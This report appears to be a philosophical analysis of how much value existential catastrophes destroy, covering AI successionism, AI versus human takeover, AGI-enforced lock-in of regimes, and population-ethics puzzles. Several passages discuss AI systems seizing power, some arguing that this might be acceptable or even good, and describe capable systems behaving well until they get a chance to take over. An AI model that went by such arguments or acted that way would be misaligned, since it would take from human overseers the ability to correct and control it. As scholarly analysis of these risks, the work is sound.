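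His main premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He supports it with a more widely accepted principle, which forbids us to benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more as a result. A choice that affects the far future usually changes which people come to exist, so it rarely makes any particular person worse off than they would have been. On this account, ruining the climate must be wrong because it leads to a lower level of well-being when a higher one was available. The same complaint applies to people who decline to create a better-off population, even if harming is generally worse than failing to help.

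Shiller argues that land, energy and materials are limited, and that artificial beings would get more well-being from them than humans would. Critics may say that perfect beings would have shallow lives, since overcoming difficulties is part of what makes a life good. Shiller agrees that difficulties matter, but answers that designers could build some in.

If artificial lives produced three times as much well-being from the same resources, replacing humans with them would be a gain of 200 percent on the scale. But Shiller reaches this conclusion by assuming that people design the successors to be conscious, kind and wise, which rules out most of what worries the pessimists. He could therefore consistently think that an unplanned AI takeover would destroy nearly all future value.

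Barnett's argument is bolder because it covers unaligned AI. He argues that if what matters is the total amount of satisfied preference or happiness in the universe, it makes no difference in itself whether those preferences resemble human ones. In his view, wanting to make paperclips is no sillier than wanting a luxury watch, and AI systems might enjoy their paperclips as much as people enjoy their watches. From this total utilitarian perspective, he considers alignment work roughly neutral in value, with great uncertainty in both directions.

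One could reply that humans, unlike paperclip makers, would use some of their resources to create happy beings on purpose. Barnett doubts they would do much of this, because few people are total utilitarians, and people now seem to bring other conscious creatures into existence mainly to eat them. He expects people with aligned AI would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

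Greenblatt thinks that deliberate good works matter far more than well-being that arises as a by-product. Suppose, for example, that a star used to create good lives produces 100 units of value, while a star used for anything else produces 1 unit through its users' satisfaction. If humans devote 5 percent of stars to creating good lives, they average 5.95 units per star. Conscious AI systems that devote none average 1 unit, or 17 percent as much. If humans devote only 0.1 percent, they average about 1.1 units, and a future run by the AI systems has 91 percent of the value of a human one. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how generous each civilisation would be with a small part of its resources.

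Bentham's Bulldog thinks that if there are moral truths, the morally reflective AI systems he favours would probably find them and build a nearly optimal world. He also guesses that a human-run world would achieve less than 1 percent of the optimum, so by his estimates, handing over to these systems would make the future more than 100 times as valuable. The 1 percent figure is the product of two guesses of "below 10 percent", so it should carry about as much weight as they do.

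### Would it matter that nobody was human?

In all these arguments, humans are one possible way of producing something valuable. Other people think humanity's survival matters in its own right. The essay *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* calls keeping humanity human the most ignored of the obvious long-term goals, and one the average person would certainly care about.

Barnett calls this view "human species preservationism" and objects that it is speciesist, because it implies that an AI civilisation could not be as valuable as a human one, even in principle. He also thinks the living would have to give up too much for it. Someone who holds it might accept a 100-year delay to a cure for ageing, and the billions of early deaths that would follow, to lower the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point. Barnett thinks extinction through AI would be bad mainly because it would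 kill everyone alive at the time, and he doesn't think that would be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades.

The charge of speciesism doesn't apply to every version of the view. Someone can regret the death of a language without thinking that the speakers' grandchildren matter less for speaking another one. Likewise, someone can give AI systems' welfare full weight and still regret the end of human families, traditions and projects. If they assign 30 percent of the future's value to the continuation of humanity and 70 percent to welfare of any kind, then replacing humanity with a flourishing AI civilisation would lose 30 percent of that value. The argument about ageing still counts against their view, but only in proportion to the weight they choose.

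Shiller grants that our attachment to our species is understandable but says he can't find a weighty justification for it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, by contrast, predicts that ideologies welcoming replacement will spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and the pain eases if replacement seems heroic or inevitable. Attachment to our species and relief from that pain might each explain why people hold a view, but neither explanation shows that the view is false. A forecaster who finds one explanation convincing should probably also consider whether the other applies to their own opinions.

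### Who agreed to the handover?

Shiller rules out forcing replacement on anyone. He imagines a gradual change in which each human generation is smaller than the one before and the last humans have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether anyone has a duty to take part, and he would not bar people from having natural children.

Few people may be willing to let AI replace humanity. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invite-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Company leaders don't publicly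 call for AI to replace people either. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting to build tools for people and "not entities to replace them".

Bentham's Bulldog suggests a way for AIs to come to run the world without a revolution. If digital minds are conscious, liberal principles already imply that they should have political rights. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions, much as each new generation of humans takes over from the last. Humans could keep control of nearby resources. He would first want evidence that the systems had no hidden aims, held stable preferences that changed only for good reasons, and had made good decisions when less was at stake, such as when running companies.

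Digital minds can be copied, which weakens the comparison with generations. Eight billion humans would have 0.8 percent of the votes in an electorate with a trillion digital minds. Whoever decided which minds to copy, and how many times, could decide the election. A company or government could therefore take power through a handover that followed every existing rule.

Christiano favors caution because waiting gives people a chance to learn whether a successor would be good before they hand over control, a reason that doesn't depend on rights. Suppose successors are equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, compared with 1 for a human future. Handing over now has an expected value of 1, the same as staying in control. But if people could find out which kind of successor they had while they were still able to refuse, they would hand over only to the good kind, and the expected value would be 1.5.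 This is why he would build aligned AI even if he knew how to build an unaligned system that was probably a good successor.

### Estimating the parts

A forecaster can estimate the value of an AI-run world in parts. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the successors have experiences that matter morally, and that if they do, their aims would lead them to achieve 40 percent of the value of a human future. The retained value is then

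0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

and the fraction lost is 80 percent. This treats unconscious successors as worthless, which Greaves's footnote gives a reason to doubt. If a world run by unconscious successors has an expected value of 0.1, because they might create happy beings, the total becomes 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.25.

The legitimacy of the handover can affect the estimate. Someone may think a future founded on theft is worth less, however well it turns out. If they take off a tenth for this, a future they would otherwise value at 0.2 is worth 0.18. A total utilitarian would take off almost nothing, since one wrong at the start is tiny compared with billions of years of good lives.

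Whether the successors took power legitimately is also evidence about their aims, and it can change the estimate a lot. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to have good aims, worth 0.7, or bad aims, worth 0.1, for an average of 0.4. Suppose also that systems with bad aims seize power 40 percent of the time and those with good aims only 5 percent. If a takeover happens, the chance that the aims are bad is 89 percent, so the average drops from 0.4 to 0.17 and the retained value from 0.2 to 0.08. Forecasters who have already lowered their estimate for this reason, as Greenblatt has, would count the evidence twice if they lowered it again.

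Of these parts, the aims are the easiest to study. Researchers can test how AI systems behave when they have an opportunity to misuse power, examine their internal workings for hidden motives, and compare systems trained in different ways. But researchers would still have to predict from these tests what the same systems would do with a galaxy, and experiments can't settle the moral question of which aims are good.

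Consciousness is much harder to judge. Barnett argues that it probably isn't rare, because octopuses and humans both seem to have it although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. He adds that leading theories explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, which a computer could also do. The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans, unlike AI systems, are animals with neurons and were shaped by natural selection. What AI systems say about their own feelings is also poor evidence if they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that AI systems with sentience and moral status might arrive soon or might never arrive, so almost any number could replace the 50 percent.

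The probability that the successors have feelings also affects the baseline, since a human-run future might consist mostly of digital minds too. Suppose 80 percent of its value would come from minds of the same kind as the successors. If those minds feel nothing, and humans create them without realising this, the human-run future is worth 0.2 instead of 1. With even odds, its expected value is 0.6, so a successor-run future worth 0.2 has a third of the baseline's value instead of a fifth. If the minds do have feelings, humans might treat them badly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. A future in which humans kept control by exploiting trillions of conscious machines would be a poor baseline for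 measuring losses.

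## How much is lost when a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent?

Humans could keep power over AI systems and still lose most of the future's value if a few people used those systems to rule everyone else and could never be removed. The forecaster in the worked example put the value of a lock-in at 0.3, compared with 1 for a future without catastrophe. To choose such a number, a forecaster has to estimate how good the world would be under the regime and how likely the regime is to end.

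### How AI could make a regime permanent

Regimes are vulnerable because rulers die, their heirs want different things, and soldiers and officials sometimes change sides. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove these weaknesses. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work people can.) William MacAskill, summarising their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), imagines a dominant country, company, alliance or world government that wants to enforce some constitution indefinitely.

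The rulers first train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then give it the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or the rulers might build all military and police robots to obey the constitution, stop anyone from building disloyal machines, and consult the AGI about unclear cases. They also store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places so that no single attack can destroy them all.

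AI systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, so the rulers reload the original AGI to check the current ones. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard, where the regime keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies of one perfectly loyal model.

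The ruler might not die either. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to upload his mind or train an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

A regime could become permanent without having all this technology at the start. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", so the decisive moment could come well before anyone can build a permanent regime.

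The main reason to doubt that a regime or set of values could become permanent is that civilisation has never stopped changing. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, though not that ours will. He also argues that the usual causes of change could run out. New inventions would stop upsetting governments once people had invented everything they could. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and separate states could last just as long if defending territory became much easier than attacking it.

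*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. Autonomous AI agents can break the law, work against the regime and cross its borders, and they have no loyalty to it. If AI also takes people's jobs, more citizens will be discontented. This is a good argument against permanence for a state that depends on unreliable AI and competes with other states. It is weaker against the regime that MacAskill describes, which has a reliably loyal AGI and no serious rivals. The argument's force therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can build an AGI that loyal.

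Even a very stable regime may not be permanent. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling in each century would last about 10,000 years on average. For it to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its risk of falling would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century.

### How much does a chance of escape help?

Greaves doesn't say how good or bad the world would be under her dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. Suppose it is worth 0.2, and that escape would restore the full value of a future without catastrophe. The retained value is

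0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208

and the loss is 79.2 percent. With no chance of escape, the loss would be 80 percent. In general, if q is the chance of escape and w is the value of the world under the regime, the fraction lost is (1 − q) × (1 − w).

| Chance of escape | Regime worth 0 | Regime worth 0.2 | Regime worth 0.5 | Regime worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| 1% | 99% | 79.2% | 49.5% | 9.9% |
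| 5% | 95% | 76% | 47.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 40% | 8% |

Doubling the chance of escape from 1 to 2 percent lowers the loss from 79.2 to 78.4 percent, while doubling the regime's worth from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers it from 79.2 to 59.4 percent.

The regime's worth, w, usually matters more than the chance of escape, q, although the formula treats them alike. The loss is the same for a regime worth 0.2 with a 1 percent chance of escape as for one worth 0.01 with a 20 percent chance. But a regime only counts as locked in if escape is very unlikely, so q has to be small, while w could be close to 1, close to 0 or, if life is bad enough, negative.

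The chance of escape matters more to people who don't think the regime is locked in. The resistance in Secret Lock-in might put that chance at 90 percent, because they don't know about the rulers' technology. With w at 0.2, they would estimate a loss of only 8 percent.

Overthrowing the rulers may also fail to restore the full value, because the rebels may share the rulers' values. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular ruler or regime does. He points out that it could matter in the long run whether the United States or China came to dominate the world, even if the winner's system of government later changed completely. So forecasters should set q to the chance that the bad values lose their influence, which may be lower than the chance that the government falls.

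### What is the regime worth?

If value is the sum of everyone's welfare, a regime's value depends on how many people live under it and how well they live. A regime with half the population of a free world and 40 percent of its average welfare would have 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the free world's value.

Most of those people may be digital. Suppose that 99 percent of the welfare in a free future would belong to conscious digital minds. A regime that treats its human citizens perfectly but gives the digital minds lives no better than not existing would be worth 0.01 as much as the free future. This could happen without a dictator. MacAskill worries that once people can choose the values of their children and of the AI systems they build, they may lock in the moral views of their time. He cites Max Planck's idea that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace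 them. Morality may improve in the same way, and it might stop improving if each generation designed the next to agree with it. A society that had decided digital minds don't matter might hold that view permanently.

How a permanent regime uses space could matter as much as how well its people live. A ruler who feared rebellion in distant colonies might forbid anyone to leave the solar system. Someone who values every star equally would count this as a nearly total loss, even if everyone on Earth lived well.

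MacAskill thinks the subjects of a permanent dictatorship would more likely support it than secretly hate it, because their rulers would have designed them that way. The regime wouldn't need surveillance, since it would know that nobody would rebel. Designing subjects this way could raise the regime's worth (w) and remove the chance of escape (q). If w rose from 0.2 to 0.6 and q fell from 1 percent to zero, the loss would fall from 79.2 to 40 percent. But someone who thinks happiness is worthless when a ruler has designed people to feel it would put the loss at 100 percent.

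How much is lost also depends on the ruler's character. MacAskill expects global dictators to be unusually sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and so more likely than an average person to do things like torture their enemies for fun. They also wouldn't have to listen to anyone who disagreed with them about morality. A commenter on *How to make the future better* agrees that seizing power has historically favored such people, but thinks a takeover that relies on AI might require less political maneuvering and less desire to dominate others.

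Even a decent dictator would prevent people with different moral outlooks from trading. Suppose one group wants to fill distant galaxies with happy digital minds and another wants to keep the Earth wild. If they share power, the first group can have the galaxies and the second can have the Earth, so both get almost everything they want. A dictator from the first group might cover the Earth with computers for a tiny gain. If the two outlooks are given equal weight, this destroys half of the value.

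Lock-in isn't always bad. MacAskill thinks two countries might both benefit from an AGI-enforced treaty that saved them from a war, though he adds that the treaty need not last forever. If a locked-in constitution makes the future better than it would otherwise have been, the fraction lost is negative.

### Would rule by a few humans be better than rule by AI?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by one person or a small group. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. He thought the AI systems of early 2025 were already kinder, more patient and more honest than people.

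The relevant comparison, though, is between the AI systems and the people that would seize power, and neither group may be typical. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept limits on its power. Davidson thinks it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, since a system could care about human welfare and seize power to promote it. A person who took over the world would probably be more self-obsessed and ruthless than most. He also thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to hurt others out of sadism or revenge, and to make disastrous mistakes unless they follow an AI's advice. But he allows that a ruler with nothing left to gain from mistreating people might behave better than expected.

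Davidson also thinks current AI systems may be a poor guide to future ones, because developers may train future systems mainly on tasks that a computer scores automatically, such as writing software. That could produce systems that care about finishing tasks efficiently and would use the future for something of little value to humans. He still expects them to have some of the kinder aims that developers now try to instil.

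Several commenters on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* are less optimistic than Davidson. One points out that AI systems trained by reward often learn goals quite different from those their developers intended. Another argues that any sufficiently capable system, whatever its goals, would behave well until it had a chance to take over, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence of what those goals are. A third thinks Davidson is right if aligning AI is easy and wrong if it is hard.

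Suppose, for illustration, that a human takeover is worth 0.3, and an AI takeover is worth 0.5 if alignment is easy and 0.02 if it is hard. The AI takeover is then less bad in expectation only if the probability that alignment is easy is above 58 percent. That probability must be conditional on AI systems having taken over, which is itself evidence that alignment is hard.

Commenters also disagree about extinction. One says that almost no competent human wants everyone dead, and that as long as people are alive, the world could become better again. Another replies that past conquerors needed other people's help, and that if Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred, he might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. The first commenter thinks that even tyrants want other people around, if only to be feared by them, but the second expects AI companions to satisfy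 tyrants just as well. If the regime is worth at least as much as extinction, a 1 percent chance of escaping it reduces the loss by at most one percentage point. So the first commenter's point about recovery makes much difference only if humanity's survival matters in its own right or the lock-in is weak.

Another commenter says that power-seeking people rarely care much about what happens in other galaxies, so a dictator might make life terrible nearby and leave most of the universe alone. Someone else objects that a selfish dictator would turn all reachable matter into stores of energy to stay alive for as long as physics allows. If value is proportional to resources, the loss depends far more on what share of the galaxies the dictator takes than on how the dictator treats people on Earth. Even a cruel ruler would destroy very little of the future's value by leaving nearly all the galaxies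 to free people.

The two kinds of takeover also overlap, since a human dictator would rule through AI systems and a ruling AI would have learned from humans. Some precautions help against both. One commenter concludes that companies should protect their models' weights from theft, because the people most willing and able to steal them might be worse rulers than a typical AI system.

### Does the loss have to be permanent?

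Lock-in is by definition permanent or nearly permanent, but a brief event can destroy just as much value. In Greaves's example, a sadist fills this century with tormented people. Suppose the torment is worth −100 and the future after 2200, when the world is back to normal, is worth 100. Then the sadist reduces the value of the future from 100 to 0, as immediate extinction would.

Greaves notes that even this loss is permanent in one sense, because the value of the future counted from the 2020s will always be 100 lower than it would have been. But the future from 2200 onward is still worth 100, so people living then have lost none of it. A permanence requirement therefore excludes the sadist only if the loss must remain however late one starts counting. A scale of lost value doesn't need this requirement, since the length of a bad period already affects the size of the loss.

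Suppose humanity's future lasts 10 billion years and each year has the same potential value. If a regime achieves only 20 percent of that value for the first 10,000 years and humanity then recovers fully, 0.00008 percent of the total is lost. If the regime rules for half of those 10 billion years, 40 percent is lost.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever. If the aliens then restored freedom, a regime worth 0.2 would have lost 8 percent of the value in this example. But they might take its territory instead, and humanity would recover nothing.

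A short-lived regime can also do permanent damage. MacAskill says that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take no more than a few hours of the Sun's total energy output. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. A dictator who spent just ten years in power sending out spacecraft designed to spread his values could see to it that those values still prevailed in most of the galaxies long after his government on Earth had fallen.

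## Does the scale hold up across different moral views?

This report has so far counted immediate extinction as a loss of 100 percent, which is a sensible benchmark only if extinction would be very bad. Greaves assumes this for simplicity and says that people who reject the assumption would need a different benchmark. They may still want a concept of existential catastrophe, because someone who thinks a painless end to humanity would be no great loss can still be horrified by a permanent AI-backed dictatorship.

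### How bad would extinction be?

On total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, extinction would be terrible if future lives are good on average, mostly because so many people would never be born. But Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the sum has to include animals. The United States alone produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and people who have studied the birds disagree about whether their lives are worth living. Humans have also reduced the number of wild animals, which is a loss if those animals have good lives and a gain if they don't. Mogensen doesn't try to work out the total, and even a total utilitarian could be unsure whether humanity's survival is better than its extinction.

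Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding it up. They usually do this to avoid the "repugnant conclusion" that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with wonderful lives. Suppose the future contains a trillion digital minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. A total utilitarian would value this future at 1 trillion, but a critical-level utilitarian who sets the level at 2 would value it at minus 1 trillion. Mogensen applies this to Robin Hanson's prediction of an economy run by copies of scanned human brains, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single job. Lives that short would probably fall below the critical level, so the whole economy could count as a moral catastrophe.

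On average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, the value of humanity's future depends on the aliens that earlier cancelled out of Greaves's formula. Suppose 900 aliens exist whatever humans do, and the human future would contain 100 people with a welfare of 5. If the aliens have a welfare of 0, the humans raise the average from 0 to 0.5. If the aliens have a welfare of 10, the humans lower it from 10 to 9.5, so human extinction would be an improvement. The aliens cancel only on additive views, where each being contributes to the total independently of the others. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that when the population unaffected by our choices is large enough, average utilitarianism gives much the same verdicts as critical-level utilitarianism, with the critical level set at that population's average welfare, which nobody knows.

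Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The simplest version counts only people who are alive now. The scale still works under this version, but an AI takeover that left all of those people alive and comfortable would count as no loss, even if nobody had any more children.

Many people with person-affecting intuitions accept the "procreation asymmetry", which says that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. This seems to favor extinction, because some future people will be miserable and creating happy people doesn't make the world better. Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a change with one bad effect and one neutral effect is always bad overall.

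His counterexample starts with a world containing one person. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 each is neutral, so the one-person world isn't better than the three-person world. Changing the newcomers' welfare from 1 and 1 to −1 and 5 is plausibly an improvement, since one gains 4 and the other loses only 2. The one-person world therefore isn't better than this new world either, even though the new world contains a miserable person.

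Neutrality can cancel out benefits in the same way. Suppose only one person exists, with a welfare of 5, and a change would raise it to 6 while adding a second person with a welfare of 1. A world with both people at 5 would be better than the changed world, because its total welfare is higher and equally shared. But it wouldn't be better than the original world, since it only adds a happy life. So the change can't be an improvement, even though it helps the first person and harms nobody. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, even if they expect every future life to be good and have other reasons to want humanity to continue.

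Negative utilitarianism, the most extreme suffering-focused view, holds that the better outcome is always the one with less suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that this would favor painlessly killing everyone, since anyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little. Mogensen adds that this follows only if animals die too, and that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously. Other suffering-focused views give happiness some weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering*, a reply to another of Mogensen's papers, argues that even a strong principle about suffering need not make extinction desirable overall, because people can combine it with other values. It also argues that people can reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it happens because everyone chooses not to have children.

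Attitudes to risk can matter as much as attitudes to suffering. Suppose the future has a 70 percent chance of being worth 1 and a 30 percent chance of being worth −1, for an expected value of 0.4. A risk-averse person might start from the worst outcome, −1, and add the possible improvement of 2 times the square of its probability. That gives −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, so this person would prefer extinction, which is worth 0. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people should be very averse to risk when their decisions mainly affect future generations, and Richard Pettigrew has used her principle to argue that someone who cared only about outcomes should prefer extinction. Mogensen rejects Buchak's argument because it relies on respecting each affected person's attitude to risk. People who might never exist have no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist, so nobody can calculate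 how good the gamble is for them.

In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Mogensen said that people should take the arguments for extinction seriously but remain committed to humanity's survival.

### When the expected future is worse than extinction

Suppose someone gives the future an expected value of −10, with extinction at 0, and then an event raises it to −5. The formula gives

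(−10 − (−5)) ÷ (−10 − 0) = 0.5

If the expected value of the future is negative, an event that makes the future half as bad counts as a loss of 50 percent, although it is an improvement. An event that makes the future twice as bad counts as a loss of −100 percent, which looks like a gain.

Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe goes wrong in a different way. An event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

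where X is immediate extinction. With α at 90 percent, the left side is −5 and the right side is −9, so the improvement counts as an existential catastrophe. An event that changes nothing also counts, because 0 is greater than −9. Extinction itself doesn't, because −10 is less than −9. Greaves can't be blamed for these results, since she proposes the test only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad.

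The formula also works poorly when the expected value is positive but small. In the table, the future is equally likely to be good, with a value of 1, or bad.

| Value of the bad future | Expected value | Fraction lost if the bad future happens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 300% |
| −0.98 | 0.01 | 9,900% |
| −1 | 0 | undefined |
| −1.02 | −0.01 | −10,100% |

Lowering the value of the bad future from −0.98 to −1.02 would be a small change of view. The drop in expected value if that future happens would grow only from 0.99 to 1.01, but the bad future's score would change from an enormous loss to an enormous gain.

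One solution is to divide the change in expected value by the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, an event that raises the expected value from −10 to −5 is a gain of 5 percent. The percentage doesn't become extreme when the expected value is close to zero, because the gap stays the same. This works for anyone who thinks the best feasible future is better than extinction, which a strict negative utilitarian may deny. For people whose concern about what humans do to animals makes them doubt that extinction is bad, Greaves suggests a benchmark that counts only the intrinsic value of human lives. But forecasters who used different benchmarks couldn't compare their percentages directly.

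Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophes as losses of expected value. Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* that this makes preventing them good by definition, but that nobody can say whether extinction is one of them without knowing whether the future is worth more than extinction. He adds that pessimists about the future may still have a reason to work on the dangers that could cause extinction. A pandemic or war that killed most people but not everyone would probably make the long-term future worse, and it might be much more likely than one that killed everyone.

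### Outcomes worse than extinction

Even when the expected value is comfortably positive, some outcomes may be worse than extinction. In the worked example, where the future has an expected value of 0.745, an outcome worth −0.5 would lose

(0.745 + 0.5) ÷ 0.745 = 167%

A very bad outcome can dominate the total even at a tiny probability, although a loss above 100 percent is not a problem in itself. Measured against a future without catastrophe, the forecaster's expected loss was 25.5 percent, of which extinction contributed 5 points. Suppose the forecaster moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to one that contains vast numbers of suffering digital minds and is worth −1,000. This adds 100.1 points to the expected loss, 20 times as much as extinction contributed. The expected value of the future also falls from 0.745 to −0.256, so using the present expectation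 as a baseline would now reverse the scores.

Whether −1,000 is reasonable depends on how much suffering the future could contain and how much weight suffering should get. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that people who allow for moral uncertainty should give bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. That weight applies to ordinary futures too. If the forecaster's ordinary future contains 1.1 units of good and 0.1 units of bad, it is worth 1 when both count equally, 0.7 when bad things count 4 times as much, and 0.1 when they count 10 times as much. At any weight above 11, it is worse than extinction. A forecaster who uses MacAskill's range therefore needs to estimate how much suffering an ordinary future contains, and that estimate could matter more than the probability of a terrible future.

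MacAskill tentatively prioritizes making good futures better over preventing "s-risks", or risks of astronomical suffering. He expects people to miss opportunities to create good things more often than they create bad ones. He also thinks s-risks are hard to reduce, and notes that many people who worked on them concluded they were "clueless" about what would help.

### Is there a limit to value?

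A tiny chance of an outcome can dominate an expected value only if that outcome can be enormously good or bad. Unbounded moral views set no limit on how valuable a future can be. On a bounded view, a future near the limit has little left to gain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that near-best futures are hard to reach on most plausible views of either kind. They test these views on a "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion people at any one time live free and wonderfully happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered.

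In Moorhouse and MacAskill's main unbounded view, value is proportional to resources. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. They also expect the value of different uses of those galaxies to vary as widely as personal wealth does, with a few uses far better than nearly all the others. A 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would then be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia confined to our solar system.

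Many people would want to put a limit on value to avoid that conclusion. But if the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, it may make no practical difference. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only very slightly. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so for changes this small, value is again roughly proportional to resources.

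The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, in which case the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Suppose the view counts them separately, with a limit of 1 on the value of good things and −1 on the value of bad things, and a single star system's worth of either is enough to get halfway to its limit. If humanity settled 10 billion trillion star systems, and all were wonderful except one terrible one, the good would be worth about 1 and the bad −0.5, so the terrible system would cancel half the value of the future. A large civilisation with plenty of both good and bad would be worth about zero, where the formula for the fraction lost stops working.

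If the view subtracts bad things from good things before applying the limit, many futures come close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but find the view implausible. If millions of galaxies of misery exactly balanced millions of galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the value of the future from no better than extinction to nearly as good as possible. If there is no limit to how much bad things can count, the view may also favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a near-best one.

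These objections are serious, but the views preferred by those who raise them have strange consequences too. They acknowledge that choosing a tiny chance of a near-best future over a guaranteed wonderful one seems bizarre. Someone who finds that gamble harder to accept than the odd effect of adding one star system could reasonably reject their conclusion.

The choice of moral view can change the score for AI takeover more than any fact about AI. Suppose AI systems take all the other galaxies, do nothing of value with them, and leave humans a common-sense utopia in the solar system. If the best feasible future is worth 1, that utopia is worth 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, in one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations. The takeover loses 20 percent of the best feasible value on the bounded view and 99.99 percent on the unbounded one.

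### Infinite and incomparable value

An unbounded view can also make the expected value of the future infinite. Suppose the future has a one in two chance of being worth 2, a one in four chance of being worth 4, a one in eight chance of being worth 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, even though every possible future has a finite value. Suppose an event then introduces a 99 percent chance of extinction and leaves the relative chances of the other outcomes unchanged. The expected value is still infinite, so calculating the loss would mean subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

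Mogensen explains that the standard axioms of expected utility theory, once extended to gambles with infinitely many outcomes, exclude such cases because they require utility to have a limit. Without a limit, a person could prefer a gamble to every one of its possible results. People who think total welfare has no limit can still make decisions with a bounded measure of it, such as an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. But the aliens' welfare then affects those decisions again. Someone who uses this curve will avoid gambling with humanity's future if the universe already contains a great deal of happiness, but will welcome the gamble if it contains a great deal of misery.

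Other views allow no exchange rate between some kinds of value. Mogensen describes a form of total utilitarianism on which any amount of "higher" goods outweighs any amount of "lower" pleasures. Someone with this view would prefer a world full of lower pleasures to extinction, but would give it up for any chance, however small, of a world with higher goods. So no gamble between extinction and a world with higher goods would be as good as the world of lower pleasures. The closest number the method can give the world of lower pleasures is 0, the same as extinction.

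People who can't compare two outcomes may still be able to give a range for the fraction of value lost. Suppose a gamble leads either to a future without catastrophe or to extinction. Someone might prefer a guaranteed takeover to the gamble when the chance of avoiding catastrophe is below 20 percent, prefer the gamble when that chance is above 70 percent, and have no view in between. The takeover's fraction lost is then somewhere from 30 to 80 percent. Learning more about AI systems need not narrow this range, because it comes from the person having no view between those chances rather than from a margin of error. People who accept the procreation asymmetry may not be able to give even a range, because they may not think that the future without catastrophe is better than extinction.

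### Averaging over moral views

A forecaster who is unsure which moral view is right might try to average the results from different views. This uncertainty will probably last, because no theory about the value of populations can satisfy all of our plausible intuitions. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) describes theorems showing that certain lists of these intuitions are inconsistent, so everyone has to give up at least one.

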